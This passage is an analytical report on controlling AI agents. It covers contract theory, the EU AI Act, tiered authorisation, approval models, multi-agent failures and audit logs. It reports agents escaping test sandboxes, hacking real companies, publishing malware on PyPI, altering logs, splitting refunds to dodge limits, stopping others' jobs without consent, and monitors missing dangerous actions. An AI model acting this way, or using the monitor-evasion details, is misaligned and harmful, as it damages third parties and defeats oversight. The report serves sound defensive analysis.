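AI may change this calculation. OpenAI's auto-review, which uses a second model as the approver, in effect applies a standard in advance. If a model can assess thousands of times an hour whether a sensible employee would take an action, standards become much easier to apply. But its answers may not be good in new situations. A reviewer built on a similar model might well miss the same problems as the agent, and it has to decide before the action, whereas a human judge rules afterwards and knows the outcome.

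### Contracts about payoffs

Economists have asked whether people need to describe the future to provide for it. They call a contract incomplete if its terms do not depend on future events as fully as the parties would like. A common explanation for this was that nobody can foresee or describe everything that might happen.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, showed that this explanation is weaker than it looks. If two parties cannot describe future events but can assign probabilities to their possible gains and losses, then under certain assumptions they can write a contract that leaves them no worse off than if they had been able to describe the events. The contract specifies only the possible payoffs, and the parties fill in the physical details once they know them.

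The difficulty is getting people to tell the truth about their payoffs. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, explains the solution using the example of a seller developing a product whose features nobody can yet describe. The seller spends money on research that raises the product's value to the buyer, and the buyer spends money on a component that lowers the seller's production cost. When the product is ready, both know its value and cost, but a court does not. So the buyer announces the value *v*, the seller announces the cost *c*, and the contract sets the price at *v* + *c* + *k*, where *k* is a constant agreed in advance.

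Because a lower *v* means a lower price, the buyer is tempted to understate it. The contract therefore lets the seller challenge the buyer's figure. To use made-up numbers, suppose the product is worth $100 to the buyer, who announces $60. The seller challenges this and offers the buyer a choice between buying the product for $80 and buying nothing. A buyer who valued it at $60 would buy nothing. This buyer gains $20 by buying it, which exposes the lie. The buyer pays the seller a fine as soon as the seller makes a challenge, but if the challenge fails, the seller must pay out twice that fine. The seller therefore gains only by challenging lies, and the buyer, knowing this, tells the truth. The buyer can challenge the seller's stated cost in the same way.

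If the announcements are honest, the price also gives both sides a reason to invest the right amount, even though nobody had to describe the product in advance. After covering the production cost, the seller is left with *v* + *k* minus the money spent on research, and so gains from any research that adds more to the product's value than it costs. The buyer ends up bearing the production cost, and so gains from any spending that reduces it by more than the amount spent.

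Maskin and Tirole's result depends on several assumptions:

- The parties can assign probabilities to their future payoffs.
- Both learn the facts afterwards, and a court can check whether a proposed action, such as delivering a particular product, is feasible.
- The best contract would treat two situations alike if they differ only in ways that do not affect what the parties want. This fails in the textbook case of an employer who uses profits to judge how hard an employee has worked.
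- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate, or else they dislike risk.

The last assumption caused the most argument. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), and Ilya Segal published a related analysis the same year. Both rely on the parties being free to renegotiate. The seller's double fine has to go to an outsider, because a buyer who stood to receive it would try to make even justified challenges fail. But just before the fine is paid, buyer and seller would both rather cancel that clause and split the money. If the buyer expects a share, lying becomes profitable again. In both models, which have an enormous number of possible situations, contracts of this kind do no better than no contract.

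Maskin's answer was to replace the double fine with a large bet between the two parties on the toss of a coin. The buyer gains nothing from the bet on average, so it isn't rewarded for making a justified challenge fail, but a seller who dislikes risk will try hard to avoid the bet. Maskin does not suggest that anyone uses such contracts in practice.

The theorem is relevant to agents because it allows the parties to be completely ignorant of what will happen physically, as long as they know the probabilities of what it will cost them (risk, in Knight's sense). A shop can come close to that position, since it may have no idea how its refund agent will fail but knows how much money is in the refund account. Liability rests on a similar idea, because a party can be liable for a loss whose cause nobody foresaw.

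OpenAI's tests were further from that position. Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran them, and it is doubtful that anyone could have sensibly estimated beforehand the probability of 700 agents attacking another company. Maskin concedes that it may be unrealistic to expect people to forecast their payoffs. Fry goes further and argues that for some AI technologies, neither the probability nor the impact of a bad outcome can be calculated. The theorem does not apply in those cases. It still shows that the strong claim is not true as a matter of logic, because a contract can deal with events that the parties could not describe. But the dispute over renegotiation suggests that the theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice, even for two companies and one product.

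### The dispute over "reasonably foreseeable"

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines partly through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) object that this definition largely ignores how harm arises in complex systems, whose many interacting parts behave together in ways that are hard to infer from the parts alone. For example, a power cut can bring down the internet connections that the power grid relies on, which causes more power cuts. AI agents connected to such networks could set off similar cascades, and a definition that relies on foresight seems badly suited to covering them.

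The criticism has merit, but the definition is broader than it looks. It includes *actual* effects, so it covers a harm that nobody foresaw once that harm has occurred, though not before. Lawyers also normally take "reasonably" to mean what a competent provider ought to have foreseen, not what this one did foresee. A risk known to others but not to the people in charge, like the benzene hazard, would therefore usually count.

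Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. OpenAI probably could not have foreseen agents leaving each other notes in a package store, but it could surely have foreseen that a test of hacking ability, run without the usual safeguards, might end in the hacking of a real company. In negligence cases, courts in common-law countries generally ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact chain of events was. If European authorities read the Act in the same way, "reasonably foreseeable" will cover many failures even though nobody had described how they would happen. If they require the chain of events itself to be foreseeable, Kolt and his co-authors are right to worry.

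Their own proposals fit the weak claim. They regard very detailed rules that try to anticipate every contingency as "inherently limited", and think open-ended standards may be preferable on balance. They also want regulators to act early, on incomplete evidence, where harm could spread quickly, because the harm from delay then multiplies while the burden of precautions only adds up. A central test they suggest is how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, which a regulator can assess without knowing what will go wrong. These proposals would have little point if rules worked only against known failures.

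Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar criticism of Article 9, though they also see some merit in it. The article requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously throughout a system's life, which suits agents because their failures often emerge only after release. Their example is pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. Each price was presumably ordinary, so a rule about individual actions would have caught nothing, and the harm was visible only in the margins of several competing stations. But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues say this arguably excludes harms that emerge from an agent's interactions in the real world and that its provider did not foresee.

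However, the text of Article 9(3) is about what a provider can mitigate, and a provider can mitigate some risks without having foreseen them, for instance by giving an agent fewer tools. Article 15 goes further by requiring high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur", and a system can be resilient against an error whose cause nobody knows. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that this requirement suits agents best, but complain that the Act defines it narrowly, mainly as backup systems and shutdown mechanisms for technical faults. An agent that pursues its goal by unacceptable means has no such fault. Neither article will be tested soon, since the EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

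The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act relies less on predicting particular failures. Under the code, providers of the most capable models should assess four named dangers, including cyber offence and loss of control, and look for others. The four are broad kinds of harm, and the code leaves their causes open. The Hugging Face breach would fit at least one of them, although nobody had described how it would happen.

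In one respect, the Act's foreseeability language even extends its reach. Many agents have no fixed purpose, so a provider might try to avoid the high-risk category by declaring that customers must not use its agent for, say, hiring. A disclaimer alone would not be enough under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. The system would still count as high-risk if the provider's own materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

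Of these critics, Reed and colleagues come closest to the strong claim. They write that regulation assigns responsibility by assuming people can predict the risks of their actions, and that agents make this assumption increasingly unworkable. They argue that under the AI Act's detailed procedures, "risks which nobody anticipated in 2024 fall through the cracks". A regulator can check whether a company carried out the required tests, but those tests improve safety only if the people who chose them guessed correctly what would be needed.

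However, they object specifically to lists of procedures, which they contrast with laws that require a result. European data protection law makes whoever decides how to process personal data responsible for processing it lawfully, whatever the reason for a failure. The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model, but the data protection regulator rejected this defence. Nobody needed to have foreseen how the system would come to discriminate, because the law already prohibited the result. The ruling came too late for the applicants, because the authority had already recovered their debts in ways that did them lasting damage.

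Reed and colleagues also doubt that duties of this kind are as absolute as they sound. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and are often lenient with a company that followed it. They find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure at a company with a sensible system for managing risk. The duty to achieve a result then becomes closer to a duty of due diligence, and a company can again defend itself by showing that it took care over the risks it knew about.

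## Tiered authorisation

A company can more easily show that it took care if it can point to limits its agent could not cross. Tiered authorisation can provide such limits, because an agent acts through software tools and a company can place a checking program between the agent and each tool. The check applies even if the agent ignores its instructions.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is one of the more detailed official guides to building such limits. It is non-binding advice to companies, but it includes case studies from firms that run these schemes.

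### From request to expiry

Suppose the refund agent decides to send a customer $620. It cannot make the payment itself, so it sends the checking program a request that specifies the tool, the amount and the card.

The program then has to classify the request. Three of the factors that IMDA lists matter most here:

- **Reversibility.** An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but it cannot take back an email to a customer. Some changes look reversible and are not, because they create obligations, as a sale does.
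- **Reach.** This covers whether the agent can only read or can also change things, and whether the effects stay inside the company.
- **Sensitivity.** Even an agent that can only read may leak personal or confidential data.

On this basis the program allows the payment, holds it for an employee or refuses it. When an employee has to decide, IMDA recommends a short request that makes the risk clear, since few people will read through a long log.

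An approval should also expire. IMDA advises that permissions should last for a limited time or a single session, should not be passed from one agent to another, and should never exceed what the person granting them may do. Permissions that don't expire accumulate, and the agent may later use any of them in a way that nobody considered when granting it.

Developers often put convenience ahead of this advice. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, asks for approval to edit files, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system, is permanent for the project or the command. The longer approval therefore covers the action that can generally do more damage. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when an already approved command looks suspicious.

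All of these steps follow the principle of least privilege, which is that an agent should have only the tools and data it needs for its task. A refund agent with no access to the payroll cannot damage it, whether the problem starts with a fraudster, a software fault or something nobody has thought of.

### Forbidden lists and default denial

The shop can write the tiers by listing what the agent must not do and allowing the rest, or by listing what it may do and refusing the rest. The second approach is called default denial. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in 1975. According to Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, those principles shaped decades of security research.

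If the shop's payment service adds a feature for issuing gift cards, an agent restricted by a list of forbidden actions can use it immediately, because nobody has forbidden it. Under default denial, the agent can't issue gift cards until an employee adds the feature to the list of permitted actions. This works even if the employee has never heard of gift card fraud.

People also notice sooner when something is missing from the list of permitted actions than from the list of forbidden ones. If an employee forgets to permit something the agent needs, refunds fail and customers complain within hours, but if they forget to forbid something dangerous, everything seems to work until the harm occurs.

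Only default denial limits harms of unknown cause, because it stops even actions that nobody has considered. A list of forbidden actions can contain only those that somebody has thought of. Default denial is therefore another counterexample to the strong claim that the tools cover only known failure modes.

However, default denial does not prevent unforeseen uses of permitted actions. OpenAI's agents left each other notes through the package store, which they already had access to. Another principle on the 1975 list, minimising whatever many users share, fits that case better because anything shared can carry information between them.

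A list of permitted actions also restricts an agent only as much as its broadest entry does. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users write rules for commands it may run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and puts the share with rules allowing any program in a language such as Python at 43%. A rule allowing any Python program looks narrow but permits nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can.

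Refusing an action is not always safe either. Massacci argues that "deny access" may no longer be a sufficient answer now that software controls cars and planes. The same applies to some office work. Refusing a refund is nearly harmless, because the customer can wait a day. But if the checking program refuses the next step when an agent is halfway through moving a customer database, the shop may be left with two incomplete copies.

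IMDA recommends denying an action when the human approver cannot be reached, or when an agent attempts something new for which the company has no approval policy. The second rule is the one that matters for unidentified risks. But IMDA mentions it only as the last of four examples of automated monitoring, so a company could follow most of the framework without adopting it.

### Three schemes in use

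The table compares CodeBuddy's scheme with two others. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to answer internal IT requests and described its scheme to IMDA. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the tiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

| Scheme | Allowed outright | Needs approval | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
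| Dayos's IT agent | Password resets, access requests and status enquiries (60% of requests) | Repairs to connections between systems and changes to account charts (30%), which an engineer must sign off | Releases of new software, security changes and changes to permissions (10%), which people handle |
| Tencent's CodeBuddy | Reading files | Editing files, running shell commands and using the network | External tools that the user's rules deny |
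| Claude Code in auto mode | Reading, searching and editing files inside the project | Nearly everything else, with a second model as the approver | Sending code or secrets outside, and anything the user adds |

Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It audits a sample of the automated requests every two weeks.

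Auto mode depends less on sorting actions beforehand. The approving model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. It has more than 20 rules about what to block, and a broader principle that anything the agent chooses to do on its own is unauthorised until the user permits it. This resembles default denial, except that a model has to interpret what the user said. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code escalates to a person.

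### Actions in the wrong tier

Every tier depends on somebody's estimate of what an action can do, and an unidentified risk is often an error in that estimate. Dayos, for instance, lets its agent reset passwords because it regards every action in the lowest tier as fully reversible. If the agent gives the new password to an impostor, the employee can get another one, but nobody can undo what the impostor read or sent in the meantime. Dayos treats reversibility as a property of the action alone, when it also depends on who asked for the action. Asking the user to confirm the result would not help, because the impostor would be the one confirming. Dayos reports no such incident, and its other security measures may well prevent one.

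Anthropic's internal log includes cases where an agent misjudged what its actions would affect. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Deleting a branch or a job is an ordinary action, but its authorisation tier depends on who owns the branch or job.

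More context helps the approving model classify actions correctly. Auto mode now checks the destination before approving an upload, because code that is routinely uploaded to a team's private store may leak if it goes to a public site. Anthropic could add this check only once it knew that destinations matter. The next misclassification may depend on some other fact that the approving model isn't given.

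Anthropic tested the approving model on 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real sessions while trying to be helpful. The model let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic had also already recognised these kinds of action as dangerous, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that the model could catch unfamiliar ones.

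### Sixty refunds of $490

Harm can also build up from actions that are each in the right tier. Suppose the shop raises its limit so that only refunds above $500 need approval. One night its agent issues 60 refunds of $490 each. No employee receives an approval request, and the shop loses $29,400 without the agent breaking a rule.

If the shop also sets a cumulative cap of $5,000, the first ten refunds still go through, because they total $4,900. The eleventh would bring the total to $5,390, so the checking program stops it. The shop loses a sixth of what it lost without the cap, and nobody needs to know whether the cause was a fraudster, a software fault or an agent that had come to associate refunds with praise.

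The cap works because it measures the quantity in which the harm accumulates, whereas the $500 limit looks at each payment separately. Its protection depends heavily on how the shop sets it up:

- If the total resets every midnight, the agent can issue ten refunds a day and finish all 60 on the sixth day. The cap then mainly buys time, which is useful only if an employee investigates when it is reached.
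- If the shop runs six copies of the agent and counts each one's refunds separately, each copy can issue ten and all 60 go through in one night.
- If honest refunds usually come to $8,000 a day, the cap will stop the agent every day, and employees will soon raise it without asking why.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses such a scheme for the agent that handles its monthly payroll. Before each run, according to IMDA's case study, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at the base salary bill plus a margin. The authorisation covers only that month's run, and secure hardware blocks anything outside it. The cap limits the company's loss from any overpayment, whatever its cause, but it cannot detect when a correct total has been divided wrongly.

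Many harms can't be measured as a total in money, so for these the check has to consider the steps together. Auto mode's approving model treats a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the model judges what the program would do. This blocks an obvious way to build a forbidden action from permitted steps, but the model still has to recognise the result as harmful, whereas the shop can stop refunds at $5,000 without judging whether they are harmful.

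### Approvers who stop reading

Human approval seems to be the part of the scheme best suited to risks nobody has identified, because a person can object to something no rule mentions, but only if they read the request.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. Anthropic compares these requests with Claude's plans for whole tasks, 39% of which users reject. Users may just disagree with plans more often, but they evidently read some of what Claude shows them.

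Anthropic paid for a study that measured attention directly in 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that people had approved. People blocked only six that auto mode had missed, so having a person review the commands it allowed would have raised the total from 937 to 943. This second check might add more in practice, because a person who saw only a few requests a day would probably read them more carefully.

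Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose. People guarding their own code may do better, but they would have to improve a great deal to reach 89%. For unidentified risks, the larger limitation is that the planted commands were obviously dangerous. Tired approvers missed dangers they were able to recognise, so they are unlikely to do better with unrecognisable ones.

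A model that checks actions doesn't tire, but its designers still have to choose how often it interrupts. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower second check cut this to 0.4%, but let through 17% of the 52 dangerous actions, up from 6.6%.

Some evidence suggests that a model can improve against attacks it has not seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode, told Anthropic what had worked, and tested the strengthened version on attacks it had kept secret. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. The secret attacks were new examples of the kinds of harm Apollo had set out to test, such as data theft, so this is evidence about unfamiliar methods more than unfamiliar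 harms.

IMDA suggests that companies track how often approvers reject requests and how quickly they answer. A low rejection rate may mean approvers are rubber-stamping requests, but it may equally mean the agent rarely makes mistakes. Companies could tell which by planting a few harmless fake requests among the real ones, as the study did.

Companies can also ask for approval less often and at better moments. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that constant requests tire people and lead them to approve out of habit, and that approvals should come before consequential steps that are hard to reverse. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 40 clearly showed how the agent's use of tools was controlled, but only six clearly showed where the approval points were. Companies may have good approval points that they don't publish, but customers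 and regulators usually cannot check.

### Several agents with one owner

Two agents doing their assigned jobs could also produce the $490 refunds. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, and a second agent that protects revenue by blocking refunds above a threshold. If the support agent splits large refunds into smaller ones to avoid the blocks, each agent stays within its permissions, but the company loses control of its refunds.

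*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a team of cooperative agents behaves as safely as one agent running the same model. The team and the single agent were each asked to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The team had a manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders. The team and the single agent each ran about 30 times per model.

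With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test set had 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of them on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

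Diffusion of responsibility, where each team member leaves a problem to the others, seems to be the main explanation for the sepsis result. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but shrank to about four once Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for those three behaviours. The explanation worked much less well for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

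A permission check would not have caught this problem, because tiers only govern actions that an agent requests, and the harm came from actions that no agent took. The coders shared a workspace and had the tools to edit its files, but they tended to keep to their own part of the job.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Together, these two changes raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team.

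That remedy is in tension with least privilege. In its advice on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, IMDA warns against a single "all-powerful" agent and recommends several with narrow roles. Narrow roles limit the damage any one agent can do, but in the sepsis task they also left no agent responsible for the whole task. A company that divides work among agents may therefore need to give one of them broad authority and monitor it more closely. The evidence for this comes only from Claude models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety and another goal.

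When one agent delegates work to another, the second receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over, while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice. It also reviews what the second agent did before the results go back to the first.

### Agents with different owners

A company can at least change the rules for all of its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common control exists over the agents that meet in them. In the simplest case, one organisation governs all the agents. In shared environments, such as a marketplace, several organisations accept common rules but none can impose its own. In open environments, such as the public internet,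 there is no central authority. At each step, the company that deployed the agent holds a smaller share of the available controls, and some failures arise between agents where "no single organisation's controls can reach".

Agents that serve different people cause problems even without the open internet. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings, in which people shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The teams produced worse results for the group in every setting. With the shared computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, against 64% for the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

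Part of the problem there was that many agents did nothing. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Another part was that the tools let any agent stop or shrink anybody's job. Agents running GPT and Qwen models did this to others without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Another model judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.

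Runs in which an agent stopped another user's job usually scored higher for the group as a whole. An approval rule based only on the group's score might therefore have allowed this, although the person whose job was stopped would surely object. A simple rule that an agent may stop only its own user's jobs would have prevented it, but the group's score would have been somewhat lower.

The group orders offer the clearest lesson about what to authorise. In each scenario one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not yet received it when it committed. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with different rules and counted how many now honoured the request:

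| Rule for placing the order | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place it | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No agent may place it with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Restricting who could place the order made almost no difference, but a condition on when an agent could place it helped. The researchers devised that condition after finding the cause, so it is a remedy for a known failure. However, it doesn't mention side dishes or any other particular request, and it would probably prevent other mistakes that come from acting before reading.

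Such a condition needs someone who runs the shared platform and can enforce it. Without one, a company can still restrict what agents do on its own systems. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, lets agents that come with outside software act only within that software by default, because vendors may not have tested what happens when agents act across several systems. This default denial at the boundary between organisations limits what those agents can do to MSD's other systems, but MSD cannot set permissions for agents that belong to strangers.

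The refund example shows that this may leave very little. Suppose a fraudster's agents make one false claim for $490 at each of 60 shops. The total loss is again $29,400, but each shop sees a single refund below its $500 limit and far below its $5,000 cap. Every shop could follow IMDA's advice in full and still pay the false claim. A payment company that served all 60 shops could add up the claims, if it had a reason to compare them.

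## Audit logging

The payment company could add up those 60 claims only if it had kept a record of each one, including claims that had looked ordinary. Audit logs are useful against unidentified risks because a company can record what its agent does without knowing what will go wrong, then review the record once it knows more. How well this works depends on what the log contains, whether anyone could have changed it, how long the company keeps it and who reads it.

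### What to record

A minimal log of the refund for the damaged shoes would hold the time, the order number and the amount. That is enough to find a duplicate payment, but not to work out that the agent paid because the customer promised a glowing review. To work that out, the shop needs the customer's messages, everything the agent looked up, each instruction it sent to a tool and the result, the model version, and the name of any employee who approved a step. If the model writes out its reasoning, the shop can store that too.

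The EU's AI Act defines what a log must contain by the log's purposes. Under Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, high-risk systems must be able to record events relevant to identifying situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after release, and overseeing its operation. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets this as including logging each use of the model and checking the log for drift, a gradual change in behaviour. These purposes don't require a risk to have been described already, so a company can justify recording events whose importance is still unclear.

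### Detecting changes to the log

A log is weak evidence if the people or agents it describes can edit it. A common protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way of finding another text with the same one. The logging program calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

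h_n = H(e_n, h_(n−1))

Here e_n is the nth entry, h_n is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and a dishonest employee changes entry 40 from $490 to $90. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint, and every later fingerprint depends on that one, so the employee has to recalculate it and the 960 after it to hide the change. A computer can do this in well under a second. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else holds a recent fingerprint. If the shop sends the latest one to its auditor every night, nobody can alter or delete an earlier entry without causing a mismatch, and the auditor doesn't need to see any customer data.

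This method detects later changes but does not show whether an entry was true when the program wrote it. METR found that agents had altered some of the records in the Hugging Face case. The program that writes the log should therefore run where the agent cannot reach it, such as inside the checking program that enforces the authorisation tiers. A second record kept by someone else also helps. If the shop's log shows a refund of $90 and the payment service's ledger shows $490, the mismatch is a reason to investigate.

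### Alarms for known patterns

The simplest way to use a log is to have a program compare each new entry with a list of suspicious patterns, such as two refunds for one order, and alert an employee when it finds a match. These alarms are fast and inexpensive to run, and the employee knows what each one means. They have the same limits as other rules, so an alarm based on an outcome covers more cases than one based on a cause.

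Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an alarm of the broader type. In August, after learning that its models had hacked real systems during tests, the company deployed a classifier to detect agents that aggressively try to probe or escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly reach the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent that reaches the internet should trigger it whether the agent bypassed a restriction or found access already open, but an agent that does damage inside the environment may not.

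### Unusual behaviour

A program can also learn what an agent normally does and raise an alarm when the agent does something else. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose such a system for agents that stay within their permissions but gradually become unsafe. One of its measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often each action occurs now with how often it usually occurs:

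D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

In this formula, q_i is the usual share of action i and p_i is its current share. D is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the refund agent usually pays 35% of claims, refuses 60% and passes 5% to an employee. If it pays 37% and refuses 58% one week, D is about 0.0009. If it pays 55% and refuses 40%, D is about 0.086, almost a hundred times as large. The shop might set the alarm at 0.02, which would detect the larger change even if nobody had a theory about why the agent was paying more claims.

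The shop can miss a slow change if it compares each week only with the one before. If the share of claims paid rises by two percentage points a week, it reaches 55% after ten weeks, but D stays below 0.001 in every weekly comparison. Measured against the original shares, D reaches 0.086 and the alarm goes off. But comparing with the original shares also sets off the alarm when the shares change for legitimate reasons, such as a batch of faulty shoes or a more generous returns policy.

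Chance also produces false alarms. Even if the agent had not changed, random variation would push D above 0.02 in roughly a third of weeks at 50 claims a week, but practically never at 1,000. The shop could raise the threshold, but would then miss smaller changes. This is a serious problem for unidentified risks, because the relevant behaviour may be so rare that the shop has few examples of it.

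Marín and Chaudhary say they would rather overestimate hidden risk and accept some false alarms. Yet the part of their system that adjusts thresholds loses two points for a false alarm and only one for a missed anomaly, which seems to favour missing anomalies over raising false alarms. They have not yet measured how well the system works. They also concede that their categories of hidden risk cover the failures documented so far, and that new kinds of failure may need new categories. D is less restricted, but somebody still has to choose which actions to count.

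Too many false alarms also teach people to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its monitors had correctly flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, but reviewers had sometimes marked the flags as false alarms. Models then went on training in those environments.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

Audit logs can reveal failures that nobody recognised at the time, provided the logs are kept long enough. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began a retrospective search of its own hacking tests, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

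All three began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises.

In the first incident, which dates from April or later, the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the fictional company and attacked the real one, taking passwords and user data. It recognised that the company was real but generally assumed it was part of the exercise.

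Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious program on PyPI, the public store where most people get Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there. One email provider required a phone number, and Claude tried and failed to find money for one. It then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Within an hour, 15 real systems had installed the program. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used passwords from it to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic defences then removed the program, without anyone needing to know that an AI agent had written it.

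In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It eventually concluded that the company was real, and it stopped.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic and Irregular hadn't noticed anything either, although evidence from April had been in the records for about three months. In at least two runs, Claude had written that it was attacking a real system.

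Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally had programs review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.99^6), and an 11% sample would have had about a 50% chance. Anthropic does not say how large its samples were. Even a sample that included one of these runs would have helped only if the reviewing program detected the problem.

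Until OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had apparently not thought to search all its records for internet access from supposedly sealed environments. The search took a day or two, so a lack of records or of tools to read them had not been the main obstacle. The search was broad enough to find failures with a different cause from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had escaped through an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that somebody had left open, which a search for that flaw would have missed.

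### The fourth incident and 481 million transcripts

For its first search, Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in an assessment in early September.

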